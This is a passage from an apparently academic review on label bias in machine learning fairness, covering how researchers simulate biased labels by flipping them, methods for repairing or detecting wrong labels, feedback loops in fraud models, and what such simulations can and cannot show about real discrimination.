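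This test was easy, however, because a straight line can separate the two classes in each group with an error rate of about 2% to 4% if the classes are equally large. The best lines for the two groups are also almost at right angles to each other, which strongly favours a method with a separate model for each group.

### Inferring a hidden fair label

*Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) treats the fair label as a hidden variable. It assumes that the fair label is independent of the group, and that the recorded label depends only on the fair label and the group. Its algorithm searches for the probabilities that best explain the recorded data under these assumptions, starting from the case where every recorded label is fair.

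In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi use this model to replace labels. They calculate the probability that each person's fair label is positive, given the person's features, group and recorded label, and make the new label positive if that probability is at least 0.5.

They tested the repair on artificial data from the earlier paper, which has flips in both groups and both directions:

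| Group | Share of people | Positive labels flipped | Negative labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority | 70% | 10% | 40% |

Half of the fair labels are positive, so about 78% of the recorded labels are correct before any repair. The repair removed more than half of the errors, raising this share to between 90% and 94%, depending on the number of features.

Repairing the labels improved a logistic regression more than one might expect from these figures. With ten features, the model's accuracy on the fair labels was 60.6% after training on the biased labels, 72.0% after training on the repaired labels, and 72.1% after training on the fair labels. Repair reduced the equalized odds gap from 51 points to 23, compared with 21 for the model trained on fair labels.

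The inferred labels also made testing more reliable. The model trained on fair labels had an equal opportunity gap of 20 points, which measured 4 points on the biased test labels and 17 on the inferred ones. Anchlia and Choi question the independence assumption behind Wang and colleagues' Lemma 1.

The reported accuracies for COMPAS and Adult are 98% and 97%. Since nobody knows the fair labels for these datasets, the figures only measure how often the inferred labels agree with the recorded ones. A method that changed nothing would score 100%, so they are no evidence that the repair worked.

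### Tracing a model's mistakes to its training labels

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* looks for training examples that cause mistakes on test data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on one test example would change if a training example counted slightly more. For training example j and test example k, the score is

−g_k · H⁻¹g_j.

Here g_j and g_k describe how the loss on each example changes with the model's parameters, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A high positive score means the training example makes the mistake worse. The method averages the scores over all the test examples the model gets wrong.

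In the experiment with handwritten 4s and 9s, 20% of the 9s were labeled "4". One threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070) and only 0.4% of the correct ones (roughly 40).

The second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct labels had high scores too. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The network was too large to compute H in full, so the calculation covered only the network's last layer, which may have made the scores less reliable.

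Both experiments depend on correct test labels. If the biased manager had also labelled the test applicants, a model that correctly picked a suitable woman could appear wrong. The method would then give high scores to the correctly labelled women whose training examples led the model to pick her. The method also had an advantage in the handwriting test, because the researchers chose the network that reacted most clearly to flipped labels.

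### When the test suits the method

Several of these tests are partly circular because the researchers injected errors that follow the rule their repair method assumes. A good result shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not how often real errors satisfy that assumption.

Suppose again that the manager mislabeled exactly the 30 suitable women with employment gaps, so that a model can predict every label from the features. The model gives these women a probability of 0, as it does the unsuitable women. Decoupled confident learning therefore finds none of the 30 errors, although it found all of them when the errors were random.

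The method can also remove correct labels. Another firm might have an accurate record in which 50 women have good test scores but only 20 of them are suitable. Its data could be identical to the hiring record, and the method would then remove the 30 women whose negative labels are correct. No method that uses only the record can distinguish the two firms.

Choi and colleagues recognise this problem in their own approach. If the recorded label could also depend directly on the features, many different versions of the hidden label would fit the data equally well. Their assumptions make the answer unique. Their artificial data satisfy those assumptions by design, so the 90% to 94% recovery rate is close to a best case.

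The fraud experiment has a similar advantage because shuffling the ages gave both groups the same true fraud rate, which a method that aims for equal rates needs. If older applicants really committed more fraud, the method would keep changing correct labels until the recorded rates were close.

The six general methods had less of an advantage because nobody had designed them for the overwriting rules. Researchers could make other tests harder by injecting errors that violate the repair method's assumption, such as label flips that depend on an employment gap.

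### Tests on real label errors

Li and colleagues also tested their method on labels nobody had flipped. They used social media posts that annotators had labelled both with a single question about whether the post was hate speech and with a more careful measure that combines eight aspects of hatefulness and excludes inconsistent annotators. They treated the careful measure as correct and looked for errors in the answers to the single question.

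Decoupled confident learning found more of these errors than the ordinary version, with similar precision, for both posts about young adults and posts about seniors. It also left a smaller share of each group's hateful posts labeled harmless. These results are better evidence than those from artificial data, although the careful measure can be wrong too, and the test covers only one subject and two age groups.

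Most of the other studies offer no comparable check. Jiang and Nachum, Choi and colleagues, and Anchlia and Choi all used real fairness datasets but had no better labels to compare the repairs with. Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to detect biased outlines in images without knowing the bias in advance, but they had no independently verified outlines, so the method's estimates on real data are indirect.

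An audit from outside fairness research shows how unevenly real label errors can be spread. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned documents and found that about 10.5% were wrong.

The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters. The original release had no published definitions of the categories, so some kinds of document may have consistently received the same wrong label. A model trained on such labels can learn the mistake as if it were part of the category.

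## From flipped labels to real discrimination

A typical flipping experiment shows that changing a fifth of one group's positive labels made a model less fair, or that one fairness method coped with the change better than another. Most readers care about employers, courts and hospitals, though. Applying the result to them takes five premises, which papers seldom write out:

1. Each person has a correct label.
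2. Discrimination works by recording the wrong one.
3. Among people of the same group and class, chance alone decides whose label is wrong.
4. The flip rates in the experiment are close to real ones.
5. A method that beats another under flips also beats it under real bias.

An unrealistic flip rate distorts the size of an effect. It is a more serious failure if the real discrimination left every label accurate, because the simulation then models a different kind of discrimination.

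### Whether a correct label exists

In the hiring example, the label "suitable" has a correct value for each applicant, at least in principle, but the label "hired" does not. Suppose that 50 men and 50 women are suitable and the firm has only 40 posts. A fair manager could hire 20 of each, or 22 men and 18 women, and many different lists would be equally fair. A biased manager who hires 40 men has discriminated against the women, but nobody can say which women should have been labelled "hired". Each post a woman loses also goes to a man, so flipping only the women's labels leaves out the men's gains.

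Predicting job performance instead of the hiring decision brings back the problem of selective labels, because the firm can't observe how the people it rejected would have performed. It can leave those people out of the data or record its rejection as if it were their outcome. Only the second choice produces anything like flipped labels. Courts have the same problem with defendants they jail before trial, who get no chance to reoffend.

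*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) avoids both problems by using an exam that every student sat, so every student has a result. A longer account of the same work, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024), adds that teachers usually mark by fixed criteria and that girls passed only 3.5 percentage points more often than boys. Volunteers then guessed the results of 856 students from short profiles, and their guesses were biased against boys. Each student therefore has a fairly trustworthy label and a biased one that came from human judgement instead of random flipping.

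Even here, "correct" has a limited meaning. Lenders points out that some students may have been able to afford private lessons, so the exam can be a fair measurement even if the students didn't have equal chances.

### When the record is accurate

If an employer pays a woman $45,000 for work that would earn a man $55,000, a census that lists her income as below $50,000 is still correct. *ABCFair* treats recent US census data as free of label bias for this kind of task, while accepting that the data contain other biases. Flipping income labels in Adult simulates errors in recording salaries, but discrimination is more likely to affect the salaries themselves.

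Whether a label is wrong can also depend on what it stands for. A list of arrests may be completely accurate but still be a poor record of crime, because the police miss some offences and arrest some people who have committed none. To keep the mathematics simple, Fogliato and colleagues rule out false arrests in their main analysis, as one-sided flips would.

Using health care costs as labels creates a similar problem. Akpinar and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give a special treatment to the patients who need it most, but only has data on the cost of each patient's care. Some minority groups have had less access to care, so their costs are lower for the same illness. Even if the hospital enforced equalized odds on the cost labels, the minority patients it selected could be sicker than the other patients it selected. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented this problem in 2019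 in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

Random flips imitate a proxy like this poorly. Suppose the hospital selects patients whose care costs over $10,000 a year, and minority patients receive a fifth less care than others with the same illness. A minority patient whose illness would normally cost $11,000 to treat has a recorded cost of $8,800 and is not selected. A minority patient whose illness would normally cost $20,000 has a recorded cost of $16,000 and still qualifies. Only minority patients whose care would normally cost between $10,000 and $12,500 get the wrong label, whereas random flips would affect the sickest patients as often as those near the cutoff.

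Past injustice is even harder to simulate by flipping labels, because it can change people's real circumstances. Suppose 50 of 100 women would have qualified as engineers if their schools had treated them equally. The schools kept 20 of them out of advanced mathematics, so only 30 are qualified today. A researcher could get the same total by flipping the labels of 20 qualified women, but those women would still have the test scores of qualified engineers, and a model could learn from the men's records that such scores should get a positive label. In the real case, the 20 women have lower scores as well, so the data may not distinguish them from other unqualified women. They probably need training, which changing their labels would not provide.

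A mathematical model of the labels can hide this difference. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) merges two parameters from an earlier bias model, one for badly measured labels and one for historical bias in the labels, because they are equivalent in that model's equations. Merging them doesn't affect the generated data, but the distinction matters for interpreting the test. If the manager recorded the wrong answer, the original labels are facts about the applicants. But if injustice changed the answer itself, they describe how people's lives might have gone in a fairer world, and a model that predicts them perfectly will be wrong about what some people can do now.

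Wrong labels are one real mechanism of injustice, and it makes sense to study them alone. Researchers who flip labels may never have meant to cover every kind. Their conclusions should then be limited to wrong labels, but many papers draw conclusions about "bias" or "discrimination" in general without saying that they have broadened the claim.

### Who gets the wrong label

Even if the labels really are wrong, it matters which people were mislabeled. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 1,000 people, and the 400 with the highest test scores have positive labels. A biased manager changes 80 of those 400 labels to negative.

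If the manager rejects the 80 people at random, about four in five people at each passing score keep their positive label. An ideal learner predicts the more common label at each score, so it still accepts all 400. If the manager instead rejects the 80 people who passed by the smallest margin, every label at those scores is negative, so the learner raises its boundary and rejects the same 80 people.

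| Whose labels change | People the learner accepts | Agreement with the changed labels | Agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at random | 400 | 92% | 100% |
| The 80 nearest the boundary | 320 | 100% | 92% |

Both rows have a flip rate of 0.2. A researcher who tested only random flips would report that this much bias does not affect an ideal learner, although the same learner can reproduce all of it when the flips are not random.

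An equal opportunity constraint doesn't help with the flips near the boundary. The learner accepts all 320 people who still have a positive label, so its measured true positive rate is 100%, the same as a perfect model would have in a correctly labelled group, but its real rate is 80%. Blum and Stangl's guarantee that the constraint recovers the best classifier doesn't apply, because it assumes random flips. Demographic parity would reveal a gap if the other group also had a base rate of 40%, since the learner accepts only 32% of the disadvantaged group.

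Random flips can also overstate the harm. At a flip rate of 0.6, most labels at every passing score are negative, so the ideal learner rejects all 400 people. If the same number of flips fell nearest the boundary, the learner would reject 240 people and accept the 160 with the highest scores.

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, build errors near the boundary into their simulation. They start from numerical scores, such as exam marks, and subtract a penalty from everyone in the disadvantaged group before applying the pass mark:

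biased score = original score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise.

If marks run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10, setting β to 0.2 lowers the mark of each member of the group by 2. Without the noise, students with 10 or 11 marks would fail, and those with 12 or more would still pass. This resembles a prejudiced examiner's marking, or the hospital's cost data, more closely than random flips do. But it requires a dataset with scores, and many datasets record only the final outcome.

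The guesses about students show how unevenly human mistakes can be distributed. The volunteers saw eight facts about each student, including sex, study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the students and predicted their marks. Lenders used the rankings to help turn the guesses into pass or fail labels. The table counts students who passed the exam but whose biased label was "fail". The figures for the other students follow from the totals Lenders gives.

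| Students | Number | Passed but labelled "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who study less than two hours a week | 184 | 66 (36%) |
| Girls who study less than two hours a week | 88 | 28 (32%) |
| Other boys | 244 | 39 (16%) |
| Other girls | 340 | 26 (8%) |

Study time made at least as much difference as sex. Boys were also twice as likely as girls to study so little, which explains part of their disadvantage. If the volunteers had wrongly failed boys at the same rate as girls within each level of study time, they would have wrongly failed about 77 boys instead of 105, compared with 54 girls. Among students who drank heavily, the volunteers wrongly failed a slightly larger share of girls (37%) than of boys (34%), but over three times as many boys as girls drank heavily.

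A simulation that flipped boys' labels at a constant rate would miss all of this. Lenders makes the same criticism of earlier work that altered labels without regard to people's other characteristics.

However, part of the pattern comes from the set-up. The volunteers had only the profiles to go on, so their mistakes were bound to follow the profiles. A teacher who had read the exam papers would have had less reason to rely on stereotypes. The researchers also showed some volunteers material suggesting that boys do worse at school, to strengthen the bias. The data are good evidence that prejudice can depend on several features at once, but they don't measure how teachers treat boys.

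### Whether the rates are realistic

Ceccon and colleagues call flip rates of 0.2, 0.8 and 1 "moderate", "strong" and "maximum" bias. These words describe positions on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't mean that a moderately biased employer misjudges a fifth of the suitable women. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues prefer to manipulate the noise level instead of making assumptions about it, which is an advantage within the experiment. But anyone who applies the result to a real record still has to assume which noise level that record resembles.

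Researchers can actually calculate error rates from the student data, but the results depend on how they convert predicted marks into labels. Lenders tried using the pass mark alone, and also tried relabelling the volunteers' two highest-ranked students as passes and their two lowest-ranked as fails.

| Error in the biased labels | Using ranks | Using the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who passed, labelled "fail" | 30% | 23% |
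| Girls who passed, labelled "fail" | 15% | 12% |
| Boys who failed, labelled "pass" | 9% | 54% |
| Girls who failed, labelled "pass" | 25% | 84% |

Both columns come from the same volunteers' judgements. Neither looks much like the usual simulation, in which only the disadvantaged group's labels have errors, all in the same direction. With the pass mark, the girls' labels are almost useless, because the volunteers predicted a pass for 88% of the girls who passed and 84% of the girls who failed.

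Outside such experiments, evidence of discrimination often gives a ratio between groups instead of an error rate for each. Suppose Black and white Americans commit drug offences equally often, and the police are twice as likely to arrest a Black offender. If the police arrest 10% of Black offenders and 5% of white ones, arrest records miss 90% of Black offenders and 95% of white ones. If they arrest 80% and 40%, the records miss 20% and 60%. Both cases fit the ratio, but they would have very different effects on a model trained on the records.

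Sensitivity analysis requires less information because it only measures how much label bias would overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues adapted the idea from causal inference, where researchers ask how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain away a result. They start with a finding based on the recorded labels and suppose that a share α of everyone in one group are positives recorded as negatives. They then work out the best and worst cases for who those people are, and raise α until the finding could change. Someone who knows the field can then judge whether that much bias is plausible.

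The hiring firm provides a small example. By the biased manager's labels, the model seemed to favour women, with a false positive rate of 29% (23 of 80) against 20% for men. Suppose that k of the 23 women were really suitable and that all the other labels were right. The women's false positive rate would then be

(23 − k) / (80 − k).

It drops below 20% once k reaches 9. Nine wrong labels out of 80 could therefore reverse the conclusion, and anyone who knew the manager would probably find that many errors believable. If the wrong labels belonged to women the model had rejected, the measured gap would instead be too small.

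The method shows that a small amount of uncaught reoffending could overturn a finding of fairness. When reoffending is measured by recorded arrests, COMPAS passes a regression test of whether its scores mean the same for white and Black defendants. It might fail if 4% of all white defendants had reoffended without being caught, and at 7% it might fail whatever scores those people had. The Pennsylvania risk score appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, but it might underestimate it if more than 13% of all white offenders had reoffended without being caught.

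The method can also show which unknown fact matters most. In COMPAS, 48% of the white defendants who went on to be rearrested had low risk scores. The figure for all white reoffenders is lower than 48% only if fewer than 48% of those who weren't caught had low scores. Fogliato and colleagues think this is unlikely, so the model probably misses a larger share of white reoffenders than the arrest data suggest.

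This kind of analysis tests how far to trust an existing model's scores. It doesn't show what the model would have learned from better labels, which is what flipping experiments are for. Running those experiments at a series of flip rates gives a similar result for training, a curve that shows how much a model changes as the errors increase. Both methods require outside knowledge to judge which part of the range is realistic.

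### Labels that a model creates

The error rate may also change, because a model in use can produce wrong labels. Researchers call predictions that change the outcomes they predict "performative", a term that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) traces to Juan Perdomo and colleagues. For example, if a bank blocks an application because a model flags it as fraud, nobody finds out whether the applicant was honest. Banks commonly label such applications as fraud anyway and train the next model on them.

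Most of these labels can be wrong even if the model is good. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters and the model flags 5% of the honest ones, which is 495 people. If it also catches every fraudster, 83% of the new "fraud" labels belong to honest applicants.

In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this cycle with over 500,000 real applications to open a bank account. They trained a model on three months of data, then moved forward one month at a time, labeling everyone flagged by earlier models as a fraudster. They set each model to a 5% false positive rate on the latest validation data. By the final round, the real false positive rate for older applicants had risen from 8% to 30%, and the gap between older and younger applicants had widened. The bank would not have noticed, because the overall rate calculated from its own labels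 was still 5%.

This happens because the validation labels count some honest applicants as fraudsters. Flagging similar people then looks correct, so the model can flag many more of them before it reaches the 5% limit.

Pombal and colleagues also tried to make the model fairer by setting a separate cut-off for each age group so that the groups' measured false positive rates were equal. The gap between the real rates still tended to widen as wrong labels built up. Discarding older training data brought the measured rate closer to the real one but seemed to increase the difference between the age groups.

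In this process, the number of errors depends on earlier models, and the errors fall on the people those models rated unfavorably, so the next model can learn them as a pattern. Flipping labels in a single round misses both features, but a researcher could reproduce them by using a model to choose which labels to flip and retraining several times. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) proposes a framework for tracking such effects over many generations of models, including models trained on data generated by earlier ones.

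### Whether rankings carry over

A developer choosing a fairness method may not need an exact estimate of harm, as long as the method that performs best on flipped labels also performs best in practice. Sharma and colleagues compared nine methods under one-sided flips and missing records. They write that they "cannot hope to re-create real-world data bias scenarios", but expect their findings to be somewhat useful.

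As a partial check, Lenders used the student data to train models on the volunteers' guesses and test them on the exam results. Two methods, massaging and exponentiated gradient, brought the predicted pass rates for boys and girls closer together but made the models less accurate about who had really passed, which Lenders calls "window dressing". Both methods had looked effective when tested against the biased labels. Situation testing, which looks for people whose label differs from those of similar people in the other group, gave better results, especially with logistic regression.

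The evidence on accuracy is a little uncertain, because Lenders also describes the models with no fairness method as the worst on both accuracy and fairness, and the two statements can't both be true.

Exponentiated gradient was one of the three most stable methods in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, so its poor performance here is a reason not to rely on their ranking. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Sharma and colleagues used the method to enforce equalized odds, while Lenders used it to enforce demographic parity. A method can also be stable without being very accurate.

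*ABCFair* tested ten methods on the same students. The methods with the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the volunteers' labels did worse on the exam results. This makes sense, since a model that predicts biased guesses accurately has learned the bias. But accuracy on the exam results rose as models became fairer, which is hard to reconcile with what Lenders found for massaging and exponentiated gradient. The studies used different models and settings, and small samples may explain some of the difference. Lenders split the data into ten parts for testing, so each test set had only about 86 students.

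Legast and colleagues compared eight methods on larger datasets, using their score penalty in place of random flips. The next table shows results for three of the methods on data from an online science course with 7,040 students. Men were the disadvantaged group and made up 82% of the class. Reject option classification reverses a model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, here to bring the groups closer to demographic parity. For the last column, the researchers removed men who had passed and women who had failed, instead of changing labels.

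| Method | Penalty, biased test labels | Penalty, original test labels | People removed, original test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Looks good | Large loss of accuracy | Creates bias against women |
| Leaving out the sensitive attribute | Looks good | Large loss of accuracy | Improves fairness and accuracy |
| Reject option classification | Looks poor | One of the two best methods | Creates bias against women |

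No method in the table does well in every column. A developer who didn't know whether the record contained wrong labels or missing people could easily pick the wrong method. Reject option classification may have suited the penalty because both mostly affect borderline cases, but it was not among the stable methods in Sharma and colleagues' comparison.

One result does carry over from the simulated penalty to the volunteers' guesses. In both cases, massaging looked good on biased test labels but lost accuracy on better ones. This gives some support to using simulations to identify methods that only look fair, though both studies used students' results and treated boys or men as the disadvantaged group.

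The student data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could flip the exam results at random, at the same four rates as the volunteers' errors, and train the same methods on both the flipped labels and the volunteers' labels. The two sets of labels would then differ only in which students' labels are wrong. If the methods ranked in the same order on both sets, random flips would be a reasonable substitute for this kind of bias. If they didn't, the difference would show how much the volunteers' stereotypes matter.

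### What flips can and can't establish

Flipping experiments work best for refuting general claims. A single simulation in which fairness and accuracy both improve, like those of Wick and colleagues, disproves the belief that improving one must worsen the other, even if the flip rate was unrealistic. But it can't show that improving fairness usually improves accuracy.

Researchers can also use flips to explain how an effect comes about. In a simulation, they can change the direction of the errors while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with any employer's records. The explanation applies wherever its conditions hold. If a real manager's mistakes all go against suitable women and don't depend on the other features, the cut-off for women will rise as the theory predicts. Only evidence about a particular manager can show whether their mistakes meet these conditions.

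To use a curve of harm against flip rate, a firm also needs evidence from outside its original record. It could ask a second panel to reassess a random sample of rejected applicants without knowing their sex. If the panel judged that a fifth of the suitable women had been turned away, the firm could look at how a flip rate of 0.2 affected similar models. The panel's estimate might be wrong too.

A flipping experiment can't measure how common discrimination is, because the researcher chooses the rate, and it can't show that a particular dataset contains any. *How to be fair?* (2024) assumes that both groups would have equal base rates in a fair world, and derives a condition that the data must meet if label bias produced the recorded difference. One of its two example datasets is unlikely to have arisen this way. The other meets the condition, so label bias might be the cause, but real differences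 between the groups could have produced the same data. Someone who rejects the assumption of equal base rates also can't conclude that label bias is an unlikely cause in the first dataset.
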